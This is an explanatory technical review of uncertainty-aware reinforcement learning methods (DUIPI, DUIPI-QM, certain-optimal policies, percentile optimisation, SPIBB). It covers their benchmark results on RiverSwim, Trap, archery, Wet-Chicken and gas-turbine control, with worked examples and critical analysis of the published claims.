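Hans and Udluft compared their methods with two established exploration algorithms. R-Max treats every action as having the highest possible value until the agent has tried it a set number of times. MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus) adds a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ to an action's value at each backup, which shrinks as the number of trials, $n(s,a)$, grows. Each algorithm recomputed its policy after every step. The table shows the average total reward over 5,000 steps, with its standard error, using the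 best parameters found for each algorithm and task.

| Algorithm | RiverSwim (millions) | Trap |
|---|---|---|
| R-Max | 3.02 ± 0.03 | 469 ± 3 |
| MBIE-EB | 3.13 ± 0.03 | 558 ± 3 |
| Full matrix | 2.59 ± 0.08 | 521 ± 20 |
| DUIPI | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 554 ± 10 |
| DUIPI-QM | 3.16 ± 0.03 | 565 ± 11 |

DUIPI did badly on RiverSwim. If it had not found the large reward after a few attempts, it settled for the reward of 5 at the other end of the river. Hans and Udluft explain that the error bar in state 5 stayed large throughout, but that DUIPI did not pass it back properly to the states on the left.

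Suppose the swimmer always swims right, the currents are known and only the value of state 5 is uncertain, with an error bar of 1,000. Discounting reduces the correct error bar in state 0 to 365. DUIPI gives 5.5, because each backup squares the probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and the error passes through five such states. With $\xi=-2$, the best setting found for DUIPI here, this uncertainty makes swimming right from state 0 look better by only 11 instead of 731. A steady reward of 5 has a discounted value of 100, which easily outweighs 11.

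A much more negative $\xi$ could make up for the loss in state 0, but it would exaggerate the bonus near the uncertain state by the same factor. The experiments show that the agent can explore too much. On RiverSwim, rewards rose and then fell as $\xi$ became more negative, for both the full matrix and DUIPI. In single runs of DUIPI on Trap, the agent stopped entering the trap within 300 steps with $\xi=-0.1$, but was still entering it after 1,000 steps with $\xi=-1$.

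On Trap, DUIPI did about as well as MBIE-EB, which Hans and Udluft attribute to weaker correlations between the state-action pairs. R-Max came last because its exploration depends only on trial counts. It often entered the trap even when it had to try each action just once.

The full-matrix method did not come first on either task. On Trap it trailed DUIPI by only about one and a half standard errors, but on RiverSwim it earned clearly less than MBIE-EB and DUIPI-QM. Hans and Udluft expected it to be the best method in general and attributed these results to peculiarities of the test tasks. The experiments do not support that expectation, but two small tasks are not enough to reject it. A more accurate error bar does not necessarily improve exploration, because the bonus $-\xi\sigma Q$ is only a rule of thumb for how useful an observation is. Computation time may also have limited the search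 for good parameters. One RiverSwim run took 7 minutes with the full matrix and 14 seconds with DUIPI, so the 50 full-matrix runs needed for each average took about six hours.

### Putting the error bar into the value

DUIPI-QM, where QM stands for "Q-modification", uses the same variance update as DUIPI but changes the Q-values. After each backup it replaces the new value with

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \xi\,\sigma Q(s,a),$$

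and the next backup starts from $\tilde Q$. Ordinary DUIPI uses the error bar only to choose an action and leaves the value alone.

When $\xi$ is negative, DUIPI-QM propagates the bonus like a reward. The Bellman backup multiplies it by the discount factor and the transition probabilities without squaring them. On RiverSwim, a bonus of 1,000 in the value of state 5 adds 365 to the value of state 0 if the swimmer keeps swimming right. DUIPI-QM's variances are still as inaccurate as DUIPI's, but the information that state 5 is worth exploring no longer has to be propagated through them.

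The bonuses also accumulate over time. If a controller expects to visit uncertain states at every step, the discounted sum of its bonuses can reach $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the size of one, or 20 times for $\gamma=0.95$. A small $\xi$ is therefore enough, and a large one can make the values diverge. Higher values increase the error bars, because the derivative with respect to a transition probability contains the value of the next state, and larger error bars increase the values again. Hans and Udluft report that choosing $\xi+\gamma<1$ kept this loop from diverging. Every negative $\xi$ satisfies this condition as printed, so they must mean the absolute value of $\xi$. Their best setting on both tasks was $\xi=-0.049$ with $\gamma=0.95$, just inside the limit. On RiverSwim, more exploration eventually hurt the other two methods, but they found no such point for this one and suspected that it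 lay beyond the usable range of $\xi$.

DUIPI-QM closely resembles MBIE-EB, with $\sigma Q$ in place of $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$. The two algorithms' results are within about one standard error of each other on both tasks. Hans and Udluft say that uncertainty propagation has the advantage of needing no explicit exploration bonus, but their best-performing variant adds one at every backup. MBIE-EB needs only a count for each state-action pair, and Strehl and Littman proved that it finds a near-optimal policy in polynomial time. Hans and Udluft give no such proof for DUIPI-QM.

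After the repair, $\tilde Q$ is no longer the expected return of any policy. It combines rewards that the controller would collect with bonuses that exist only in the calculation, and the error bars computed from it include both. An engineer therefore can't use $\tilde Q$ minus a multiple of $\sigma$ as a performance limit. To find the policy's expected return, she has to hold the policy fixed and evaluate it again with ordinary backups.

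Hans and Udluft left open whether DUIPI-QM also works with a positive $\xi$, where it subtracts the error bar at every backup. In the one-state example with $\xi=1$, DUIPI-QM settles at 1.43, compared with 1.32 for the full-matrix limit and 2.24 for ordinary DUIPI. The repeated subtractions happen to make up for most of the missing correlation here, but there is no guarantee that they would in another task, and the 1.43 doesn't correspond to a stated probability.

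## How is a policy with the best guaranteed performance found?

Once an engineer can compute a performance limit for any given policy, they can search for the policy with the highest limit. Schneegass and colleagues call such a policy certain-optimal. Hans and Udluft also call it ξ-optimal, and Hans prefers quantile-optimal.

The definition starts from a required probability, written $P(\xi)$. A number $Z(s,a)$ is guaranteed for a policy if the policy's true value at that state-action pair exceeds $Z(s,a)$ with at least this probability. A certain-optimal policy makes $Z(s,a)$ as large as possible for all states and actions. Since nobody knows the exact distribution of the true values, Schneegass and colleagues approximate $Z$ by the performance limit and look for the policy that maximises

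$$Q^\pi(s,a) - \xi\,\sigma Q^\pi(s,a),$$

where both $Q^\pi$ and $\sigma Q^\pi$ must belong to the policy $\pi$ itself.

### Subtracting the error bar at the end

A simpler method is to run ordinary value iteration, compute the error bars for the resulting policy, and pick the action with the highest $Q-\xi\sigma Q$ in every state. However, this can lower the guaranteed performance.

Suppose a plant has one state and two actions, A and B, which both lead back to it. Each action has an estimated reward of 1, with an error bar of 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, and the two errors are independent. The discount factor is 0.9 and $\xi=1$. Always choosing A has a value of 10 ± 5, because the discounted sum multiplies both the reward and its error by 10, so the limit is 5. Choosing B once and A from then on also has a value of 10, but its error bar is √(0.6² + 4.5²) = 4.54, so its limit is 5.46. The simple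 method therefore switches to B, but the new policy chooses B every time, which has a value of 10 ± 6 and a limit of 4.

The limit of 5.46 is correct, but it applies to a policy that nobody will run. Hans and Udluft describe the problem as considering the uncertainty for only one step. Maximising the limit requires updating the error bars whenever the policy changes.

### Updating values, error bars and policy together

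Schneegass and colleagues do this with what they call a joint iteration:

1. Set all Q-values to zero, fill in the starting covariance matrix, and give all actions in a state the same probability.
2. In round $t$, read the error bars from the matrix and find the action $a^*$ with the highest $Q-\xi\sigma Q$ in each state.
3. Raise the probability of $a^*$ by $1/t$, or to 1 if that would take it above 1. Scale down the probabilities of the other actions so that the total is 1.
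4. Carry out one Bellman backup for the new policy and update the covariance matrix using the same policy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the results reach the desired precision.

The Q-values contain only rewards, with no penalty mixed in. At the end, the engineer gets a policy and its performance limit.

The equal probabilities at the start have no lasting effect. In round 1 the step is 1, so the policy switches completely to one action per state, and since all values and error bars are still zero, the choice between actions is arbitrary. Later rounds can undo it. (The DUIPI algorithm printed in Hans's thesis scales the other probabilities by the wrong factor, so that they add up to more than 1. The equation in the 2009 paper is correct.)

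Hans also gives a sampling-based version, which keeps a separate Q-function for each sampled model. Each round, it computes the mean and standard deviation of these Q-values, picks the action with the highest mean minus $\xi$ standard deviations in each state, and updates all the Q-functions with that common policy. Because this version always picks one action per state, it can't find a policy that randomizes between actions. It can also switch back and forth between policies.

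### Why the policy can keep switching

The joint iteration might never converge if every round also moved all the probability to the action that looked best. Its inventors give two reasons.

One problem is that a policy's own action looks worse than it should compared with the alternatives. In the example with A and B, if the policy always chooses A, the error in A's reward affects every later visit, while the error in B's reward enters only once. B therefore looks better, and the policy switches to it. Always choosing B has a limit of 4, but choosing A once has a limit of 4.58, so the policy switches back to A and the cycle repeats endlessly. DUIPI doesn't have this problem because it ignores the covariance between a reward and the value of the next state. In this example, it settles on A.

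The other reason affects DUIPI too. Suppose an operator can either leave a state for a value of 10 ± 2 or wait there for a reward of 0.9 ± 0.5. With $\xi=1$, leaving has a limit of 8. Waiting once and then leaving is worth 9.9, and DUIPI computes its error bar as √(0.5² + 1.8²) = 1.87. Its limit is 8.03, which is higher than 8, so the policy changes to waiting.

Waiting looked attractive because the value of the state still assumed that the operator would leave an hour later. An operator who always waits gets only 9, with a DUIPI error bar of 1.15 and a limit of 7.85. The limit for waiting drops below 8 only after sixteen backups, and the policy then changes back to leaving. The value of the state returns to 10, waiting once looks attractive again, and the cycle repeats.

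### Why the best policy may be random

In an ordinary MDP there is always a best policy that picks a definite action in each state, because an average of several values can't exceed the largest of them. This is not true of performance limits. Suppose two actions each end the task, and each has an estimated value of 1 with an error bar of 1. If the errors are independent, a policy that picks one action with probability $w$ and the other with probability $1-w$ has the limit

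$$1 - \xi\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2}.$$

At $\xi=1$, either action alone has a limit of 0, but an even mix has a limit of 0.29. The mix has the same expected value as either action but less uncertainty, because their errors partly cancel. Schneegass and colleagues describe this as reducing risk by diversification.

The gain from mixing shrinks if the two actions depend on the same unknown quantity. Suppose both actions now lead to the same poorly known state, and its error accounts for some share of each action's variance. If the share is one half, the limit of the even mix falls to 0.13. If the share is nine tenths, the limit is 0.03, and if that state is the only source of error, mixing gains nothing.

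Diversification also helps only if the decision is repeated. If the operator decides only once, she takes one action or the other, and the total variance of the outcome is 1 whether she mixes or not. The even mix converts half of this variance from model uncertainty into inherent randomness. She is better protected if she makes the same decision thousands of times, because the results average out.

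Schneegass and colleagues expect policies to become more random as $\xi$ increases and to be deterministic when $\xi$ is zero or negative. For a single decision, this follows because a mixture of actions never has a larger error bar than the average error bar of those actions, so an agent that seeks uncertainty would not gain by mixing them.

### Do the shrinking steps guarantee the best policy?

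The step size $1/t$ lets the joint iteration produce stochastic policies and is meant to stop the switching. According to Schneegass and colleagues, it guarantees that every policy can be reached and that the iteration converges. Hans and Udluft repeat the claim, but none of the publications contains a proof. The 2008 convergence theorem covers the evaluation of a fixed policy and ordinary policy iteration, but not this update.

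Every policy can be reached because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but this also undermines the argument for convergence. In round 10,000 a probability can change by at most 0.0001, yet over the next 17,000 or so rounds it can still go from 0 to 1. A program that stops when the policy barely changes between rounds could therefore stop partway through a large change. The published argument also doesn't rule out that, if the best actions in two states depend on each other, the policy might keep switching between actions in longer and longer cycles.

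In the example with actions A and B, the iteration finds a nearly optimal policy. It converges to choosing A 60 per cent of the time, where both actions have the same limit. This policy has a limit of 6.16, compared with 5 for always choosing A. The best possible mix chooses A 59 per cent of the time, and its limit is also 6.16 to two decimal places.

The iteration fails when the two actions end the task. If one is worth 1.01 and the other 1, both with an error bar of 1, their limits at $\xi=1$ are 0.01 and 0 in every round, whatever the policy. The iteration therefore settles on always choosing the action with the higher estimate, which has a limit of 0.01, although an even mix would have a limit of 0.30. It compares the limits of single actions, which don't show how much the errors of two actions offset each other. It found a good mix of A and B only because each action's error returned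 through the value of the next state.

A better comparison is available. If the policy shifts a little probability towards action $a$, the limit of the state's value rises fastest for the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) - \xi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(Q(s,a),V(s)\bigr)}{\sigma V(s)}.$$

When the policy always takes the action worth 1.01, this expression is 0.01 for that action and 1 for the other, so the policy would start to randomize between them. The full-matrix method already computes the covariances needed for this expression, but the joint iteration doesn't use them to choose actions.

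### When the best policy depends on the starting state

The definition of certain-optimality asks for one policy with the highest limit at every state-action pair. Such a policy may not exist.

Suppose state X offers a safe action worth exactly 1 and a risky one worth 2 ± 1.2. With $\xi=1$ the limits are 1 and 0.8, so the safe action is better. Now suppose the plant starts in state Y, where a single action leads to X and gives a reward of 0 ± 3, with an error independent of the one in X. With a discount factor of 0.9, the plans have the following limits:

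| Action in X | Limit starting from X | Limit starting from Y |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.9 − 3 = −2.1 |
| Risky | 0.8 | 1.8 − √(3² + 1.08²) = −1.4 |

Starting from Y, the risky action is better because its error adds very little to the large error that is already unavoidable. Mixing the two actions does not resolve the conflict. The joint iteration compares the limits in X and chooses the safe action, which is wrong for a plant that always starts in Y. Ordinary Bellman backups can work state by state because expected values add up along a path, which standard deviations generally do not.

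### The two-state experiment

Schneegass and colleagues tested the joint iteration on a task with one state and another with two states, both with two actions per state. For the two-state task, they used ten invented transitions, five from each state. Only one of these changes the state, from state 1 to state 2. They used a uniform prior for the transition probabilities and a normal prior for the mean rewards.

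They ran the iteration with different values of $\xi$ and tested the resulting policies on models drawn from the prior, weighting each model by the probability that it would have produced the ten transitions. This gives the distribution of each policy's true performance given the data, without relying on error propagation.

The table gives the main results of the iteration. For comparison, the last column shows the limit of the ordinary policy, which takes action 1 in both states. The published rows for $\xi=0$ and $\xi=-2$ are both for this policy, so its value must be 0.421 and its error bar 0.341.

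| ξ | Probability of action 1 in state 1 | Probability of action 1 in state 2 | Published limit | Limit of the ordinary policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.52 | −0.663 | −0.943 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.55 | −0.409 | −0.602 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.60 | −0.161 | −0.261 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.106 | 0.080 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.421 | 0.421 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| −2 | 1 | 1 | 1.103 | 1.103 |
| −3 | 0 | 1 | 1.429 | 1.444 |
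| −4 | 0 | 1 | 1.778 | 1.785 |

The method works as intended for positive $\xi$. As $\xi$ rises, the policy becomes random first in state 1 (already at $\xi=2/3$) and then in state 2. Its advantage over the ordinary policy grows from 0.03 at $\xi=1$ to 0.28 at $\xi=4$. In the sampled models, random policies also varied less in performance, and the most random policy compared had the best 10th-percentile performance.

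The results for negative $\xi$ are less convincing. Schneegass and colleagues suggest using such values in competitions, where an unusually good result matters more than a reliable one. But at $\xi=-3$ and $\xi=-4$, the iteration switched to a policy that scores slightly lower than the ordinary one by the method's own measure, possibly because a negative $\xi$ reverses the bias in the example with A and B. The error of the policy's own action then raises that action's score, so the iteration can stop at a worse policy. At $\xi=-1$, always choosing A scores 15 and trying B once scores 14.54, so the iteration keeps A even though always choosing B would score 16.

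The sampled models also gave a different result from the iteration. A deterministic policy other than the ordinary one did best at the 90th percentile. For a normal distribution, this percentile corresponds to $\xi=-1.28$, but the iteration returned the ordinary policy at both $\xi=-1$ and $\xi=-2$.

Schneegass and colleagues conclude that the computed policies approximately match the truly certain-optimal ones. The evidence is limited because they plotted the sampled performance of only nine policies for the two-state task, combining three representative choices in each state. A better mix could lie between these nine. Engineers can at least guard against a bad result by evaluating the computed policy and the ordinary one with the closed form, and keeping whichever has the higher limit for the plant's starting state.

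### Percentile optimisation

Others have approached the problem as a single optimisation over complete policies. In 2007 Delage and Mannor, in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, proposed a percentile criterion for policies under model uncertainty. If $G$ is the return from a given start and $M$ the unknown true MDP, the task is

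$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_M\bigl(\mathbb{E}[G\,|\,\pi,M]\ge y\bigr) \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

The engineer chooses $\varepsilon$, the accepted probability that the policy's true value is lower than $y$. For normally distributed values, $\varepsilon=0.023$ corresponds to $\xi=2$. This criterion is close to certain-optimality, but it compares policies by one number for one start, so the conflict between X and Y can't arise. Delage and Mannor also proposed a strategy for deciding when reducing the uncertainty is worth the money, time or computation it takes.

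How hard the problem is depends on which parts of the model are uncertain. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, found that some forms of uncertainty allow an efficient solution and others do not. The easy case has known transition probabilities and normally distributed errors in the rewards. Let $\rho(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times the policy uses action $a$ in state $s$. The expected return is the sum of $\rho(s,a)R(s,a)$ over all pairs, so it is linear in the uncertain rewards, and the percentile to maximise is

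$$\rho^T\hat R - \xi\sqrt{\rho^T\,\mathrm{Cov}(R)\,\rho}.$$

The possible values of $\rho$ are those for which the expected use of each state equals the expected arrivals there:

$$\sum_a \rho(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,\rho(s,a), \qquad \rho(s,a)\ge 0,$$

where $\mu(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$. For positive $\xi$ this is a second-order cone programme, a type of convex problem that standard software solves reliably for the global optimum. The policy then follows from dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by the total for its state. It can be random where that helps.

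In this special case the expression equals the performance limit of Schneegass and colleagues for the chosen start, and error propagation is exact because the values are linear in the rewards. The convex programme therefore solves the problems on which the joint iteration failed. It mixes two independent actions that end the task, and it selects the risky action in X if the plant starts in Y.

*Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) also assumes known transition probabilities, but only partial knowledge of the reward distribution, such as limits on its mean and covariance. The rewards need not be normally distributed. If they can take any value, the problem is still a second-order cone programme for several common ways of describing the partial knowledge.

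On most plants, however, the transition probabilities are also uncertain, and the return depends on them nonlinearly. Maximising a percentile is then NP-hard in general. Delage and Mannor used a second-order approximation for this case, which is practical but does not guarantee the best percentile.

Exact methods exist for a finite list of candidate models. They represent each action choice with a yes-or-no variable and compute a separate set of values for each model. Steimle (2021) reports in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* that these methods had so far been limited to small MDPs.

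Schneegass and colleagues see generality as the advantage of their joint iteration, which accepts any covariance matrix for the transition probabilities and rewards, while Delage and Mannor's approach needs special priors. The joint iteration also needs only repeated backups, even when the transition probabilities are uncertain. But it is not guaranteed to find the policy with the highest limit, and can miss it even in problems that a convex programme solves exactly.

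## Did accounting for uncertainty produce better policies from limited data?

In the Siemens group's benchmarks, policies that avoided uncertain actions often earned more on average as well as reducing the risk of very poor results. Such caution would normally be expected to lower average performance somewhat. Schneegass and colleagues attribute the higher averages to what they call the "border phenomenon".

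### Lucky outcomes at the border

Plant operators mostly collect data where the plant already runs well, so the states bordering this region appear in the log only a few times each. Most of these border states are bad on average, but any of them can produce a high reward once by chance. If there are enough of them, a few will have done so in the log, and their plug-in values will then look better than those of the frequently visited states.

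The archery benchmark shows how easily a few lucky results can mislead a policy learned from limited data. The target has 25 fields, and the archer can move the arrowhead one field in any of four directions or shoot. According to Hans, a shot has a 50 per cent chance of hitting from the middle field, 28 per cent from the middle of an edge and 6 per cent from a corner. If the log holds one shot from each of the 16 border fields, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one hit. A field with one hit from one shot has an observed hit rate of 100 per cent, so ordinary value iteration sends the archer there. The archer would do much better in the middle, where many recorded shots have brought the estimate close to 50 per cent.

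Schneegass and colleagues note that the share of cells on the border grows with the number of dimensions. With five intervals per dimension, 64 per cent of the cells in a two-dimensional grid are on the border, and 87 per cent in a four-dimensional one. Hans and Udluft note that the problem can arise wherever a task has rarely visited states that might give a high reward, whether or not they lie on a border.

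Caution raises the average here because plug-in values based on relative frequencies don't discount a single lucky shot, and subtracting an error bar partly corrects for this. A user with a realistic prior who chose the policy with the highest posterior mean value would already discount the lucky shot. No other policy could do better on average over tasks drawn from that prior.

### Archery

Schneegass and colleagues ran the full-matrix method on two versions of the task. In the deterministic version, every move succeeds and the best possible average reward is 0.5. In the stochastic version, another action replaces the chosen one 25 per cent of the time, and the best possible average reward is 0.31. (The 0.31 is consistent with replacing the archer's choice, including shots, with one of the five actions at random in a quarter of the steps.) The logs came from random exploration in short episodes.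 The table gives the average reward over 50 trials.

| Version | Observations | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 1 | ξ = 2 | ξ = 3 | ξ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 100 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Stochastic | 500 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Stochastic | 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Stochastic | 2,500 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
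| Deterministic | 100 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Deterministic | 500 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Deterministic | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Deterministic | 2,500 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

With 2,500 observations of the stochastic version, caution raises the reward from 0.27 to the optimum of 0.31. At $\xi=1$, 1,000 observations give a better policy than 2,500 do without caution.

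With 100 observations, $\xi=2$ lowers the reward from 0.14 to 0.05, about what an archer would earn by picking actions at random. The task has 125 state-action pairs, so 100 observations can't cover them all. The error bars then outweigh the estimates almost everywhere, and the policy depends little on which actions hit the target.

More data does not always help a policy that ignores uncertainty. In the deterministic version, its reward falls from 0.35 with 100 observations to 0.32 with 500, and returns to 0.35 only with 1,000. Hans later repeated the archery experiment with 1,000 trials per setting and again found that, without caution, performance levelled off and even fell as the log grew, because a larger log contains more lucky shots from the border. Performance improved again once the log held enough shots from each border field to correct the estimates. Hans reports that the lucky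 shots did not mislead the cautious policies.

### Wet-Chicken

In Wet-Chicken, a canoeist earns more reward per step the closer they are to a waterfall, but has to start again at the top of the river after going over it. The canoeist can drift, hold the position, paddle back, or move one field to the left or right. The water at the left bank is very turbulent but does not flow towards the waterfall. Towards the right bank, the turbulence decreases and the current strengthens until it is too strong to paddle against.

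The states next to the waterfall can mislead an ordinary calculation in the same way as the archery border. On a river ten fields long, a canoeist who holds position at the left bank, one field from the edge, goes over with a probability of about 0.29. After three attempts, the chance that the log contains no falls is still more than one in three. In the estimated model, staying in that field is then safe and earns the highest reward on the river.

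Hans and Udluft generated logs by random exploration on grids of 10×10 and 20×20 fields and ran each computed policy for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps. In all their experiments, policies that could randomise between actions did better than deterministic ones. On the smaller grid, they also drew 10,000 logs of 40,000 observations each and computed one policy from every log for each setting of $\xi$. The policies' average rewards ranged from roughly 5 to 7 per step.

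Policies computed with $\xi=0.5$ had a higher average reward than ordinary policies, and fewer of them were poor. Setting $\xi=1$ made poor policies even rarer but lowered the average. Hans and Udluft also plotted the 0.1-quantile, the reward that nine out of ten policies exceed, for logs of 1,000 to 100,000 observations. This quantile describes the policies that an engineer would get from many different logs of the same river, whereas the performance limit describes how good one policy is likely to be given the one log that exists.

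So caution still helped with an average of 80 observations per state-action pair. With much smaller logs and a high $\xi$, DUIPI did worse than the ordinary calculation, because its choices depended mostly on the error bars. Hans and Udluft add that random exploration made this worse. A canoeist who paddles at random spends most of the time near the start, so the best-known actions were in the part of the river with the lowest rewards.

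### Gas turbine control

Schneegass and colleagues then applied the full-matrix method to gas turbine control. They computed policies from 10,000 observations on three grids. The table shows the average reward over 50 trials for relative frequencies ($\alpha=0$) and for the flat prior ($\alpha=1$).

| Prior | States | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 1 | ξ = 2 | ξ = 3 | ξ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
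| α = 0 | 256 | 0.736 | 0.758 | 0.770 | 0.815 | 0.837 | 0.855 |
| α = 0 | 625 | 0.751 | 0.769 | 0.784 | 0.816 | 0.833 | 0.815 |
| α = 0 | 1,296 | 0.767 | 0.785 | 0.800 | 0.826 | 0.837 | 0.839 |
| α = 1 | 256 | 0.720 | 0.767 | 0.814 | 0.848 | 0.851 | 0.854 |
| α = 1 | 625 | 0.713 | 0.731 | 0.749 | 0.777 | 0.787 | 0.771 |
| α = 1 | 1,296 | 0.735 | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.779 |

Caution helped on every grid and with both priors. The largest reward was 0.855, on the coarsest grid at $\xi=5$. That was the highest $\xi$ tested, so a larger value might have done better there. A reference controller scored 0.53.

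Schneegass and colleagues also list results that other methods achieved with 100,000 observations. Three neural methods scored between 0.851 and 0.861, so the cautious policy came within 0.006 of the best of them with a tenth of the data. The list has no results for the neural methods with 10,000 observations, so we can't tell from it which approach needs less data. Three other methods, including a form of Q-learning and one based on fuzzy logic, scored between 0.657 and 0.745 on the same grids. Ordinary value iteration with 10,000 observations did about as well as the best of these three or better, so caution alone does not explain the cautious policy's advantage over them.

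The 2008 paper does not state whether the turbine was real or simulated, but the way the tests were run suggests a simulator. The full results cover 42 combinations of grid, prior and $\xi$, each averaged over 50 trials with short random episodes from different operating points. An operator would be unlikely to allow 2,100 such trials on a working turbine. The results are therefore weak evidence about how the method would perform in a real plant.

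### Choosing ξ without knowing the answer

Schneegass and colleagues found the best $\xi$ in each row by measuring how well the policies actually performed, which an engineer with only logged data can't do. The best value also varies, from 0.5 for archery with 100 observations to 5 for the turbine on the coarse grid.

The published results still support modest caution chosen in advance. Across the 14 archery and turbine settings, $\xi=0.5$ gave a higher average reward than $\xi=0$ every time. Both $\xi=1$ and $\xi=2$ did so in 12 settings, all except those with 100 archery observations, and $\xi=5$ did so in 7. However, on the coarse turbine grid with relative frequencies, the gain from $\xi=0.5$ was less than a fifth of the gain from $\xi=5$.

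An engineer could instead choose $\xi$ from the probability with which the policy must meet its limit, but this would give different values. For a normal distribution, $\xi=5$ corresponds to a probability of 99.99997 per cent, which nobody would require just to raise average performance. Schneegass and colleagues also observed that the best $\xi$ rises with the number of observations, which they attribute to shrinking error bars. A required confidence level would not need to change with the amount of data. In these experiments, $\xi$ mainly controlled how strongly the calculation penalized rarely tried actions. An engineer might compute policies for several values of $\xi$ and compare them without running them, as Hans tried on archery and Wet-Chicken.

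None of the three benchmarks counted how often a policy's true value exceeded its performance limit. An error bar that is five times too large can still be useful for ranking actions, because a smaller $\xi$ compensates, but it would make the stated probability badly wrong. Rising average rewards are therefore weak evidence that the limits are right. Schneegass and colleagues compared limits with sampled models only on their one-state and two-state tasks.

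### Starting from the existing controller

Most plants already have a working controller, which produced the log, so an engineer may care less about a new policy's absolute performance than about not making things worse. Safe policy improvement is the search for a policy that, with high probability, is at most slightly worse than the existing one, called the baseline.

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) compared DUIPI with several methods for this task in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, sorting the methods by how each uses uncertainty. The paper extends their conference paper *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (2022), and Udluft co-wrote both.

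DUIPI belongs to a group that makes uncertain actions look worse. RaMDP (reward-adjusted MDP), another method in this group, subtracts a penalty from the estimated reward of each state-action pair:

$$\tilde R(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) - \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}.$$

This penalty is the exploration bonus of MBIE-EB with its sign reversed, and Bellman backups propagate it to earlier states as they do rewards. R-MIN similarly reverses R-Max by giving every action with too few trials the lowest possible value.

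Another group of methods limits how far the new policy may depart from the baseline, without adjusting the values. The best known is SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), which Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes proposed in 2019. The new policy must choose an action in a given state exactly as often as the baseline does if the log contains that state-action pair at most $N_\wedge$ times, where $N_\wedge$ is a threshold set by the engineer. SPIBB uses plug-in values to optimise how the remaining probability is divided among the other actions.

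Suppose that in some state the baseline chooses actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the log contains too few trials of C. If B has a higher plug-in value than A, SPIBB chooses B with probability 0.9 and C with probability 0.1, however good or bad C looks. A relaxed version may lower the probability of C but not raise it. Both versions prevent the border phenomenon, because a single lucky outcome can't make the new policy choose a rare action more often than the baseline does.

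Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes replaced the threshold with a budget in Soft-SPIBB. The new policy $\pi$ may differ from the baseline $\pi_b$ everywhere, provided that in every state

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\bigl|\pi(s,a)-\pi_b(s,a)\bigr| \le \epsilon,$$

where $e(s,a)$ is an error measure that shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$. If $e$ is 0.1 for a familiar action and 0.5 for a rare one, a budget of 0.12 lets the policy move a probability of 0.12/0.6 = 0.2 from the familiar action to the rare one. Scholl and colleagues add a variant, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, that charges only for increases. With the same budget it could move 0.24.

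These methods need to know the baseline policy, whereas DUIPI uses only the log. But a strongly cautious DUIPI policy can still end up close to the baseline, because it tends to repeat the actions that the old controller chose most often, which have the smallest error bars. This is a sensible fallback if a competent controller produced the log, but a poor one if the log comes from random paddling near the start of a river.

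### Average and worst results

The comparison uses two benchmarks, with 10,000 runs for each method. In Random MDPs, every run generates a new task with 50 states and four actions per state. Each action can lead to four states, and the controller earns a reward of 1 for reaching a final state. The baseline's performance is set nine tenths of the way from random choice to the optimum.

The other benchmark is Wet-Chicken on a 5×5 grid. Its baseline policy steers towards the middle of the river and then paddles back, but it picks a random action in a tenth of the steps. This baseline has a value of 29.8, compared with 20.7 for purely random actions and 43.1 for the best policy.

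Scholl and colleagues report the mean performance and the mean over the worst 1 per cent of runs. As in the earlier Siemens experiments, they chose each method's settings based on the actual performance of the resulting policies. For DUIPI, this gave $\xi=0.1$ on Random MDPs and $\xi=0.5$ on Wet-Chicken. Under a normal distribution, these values correspond to probabilities of only 54 and 69 per cent.

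Methods that penalise uncertain actions generally had the best mean performance, especially with large logs, and RaMDP led on Wet-Chicken. Methods that stay close to the baseline did better in the worst runs, especially with small logs. Among these, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB was the best in both mean and worst-run performance. Ordinary value iteration had a lower mean than several of the cautious methods, and its worst runs on Wet-Chicken scored too low to appear in the plotted range.

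On Random MDPs, DUIPI had the best worst-case performance of all methods once the logs were large enough. It did much worse on Wet-Chicken, and Scholl and colleagues suspect that it estimates the variance poorly in this more complex task. They chose DUIPI, which ignores correlations, over the full-matrix method because they inferred that correlations matter less in larger tasks. Ignoring them had hurt exploration in RiverSwim, which has 6 states, but not in Trap, which has 18.

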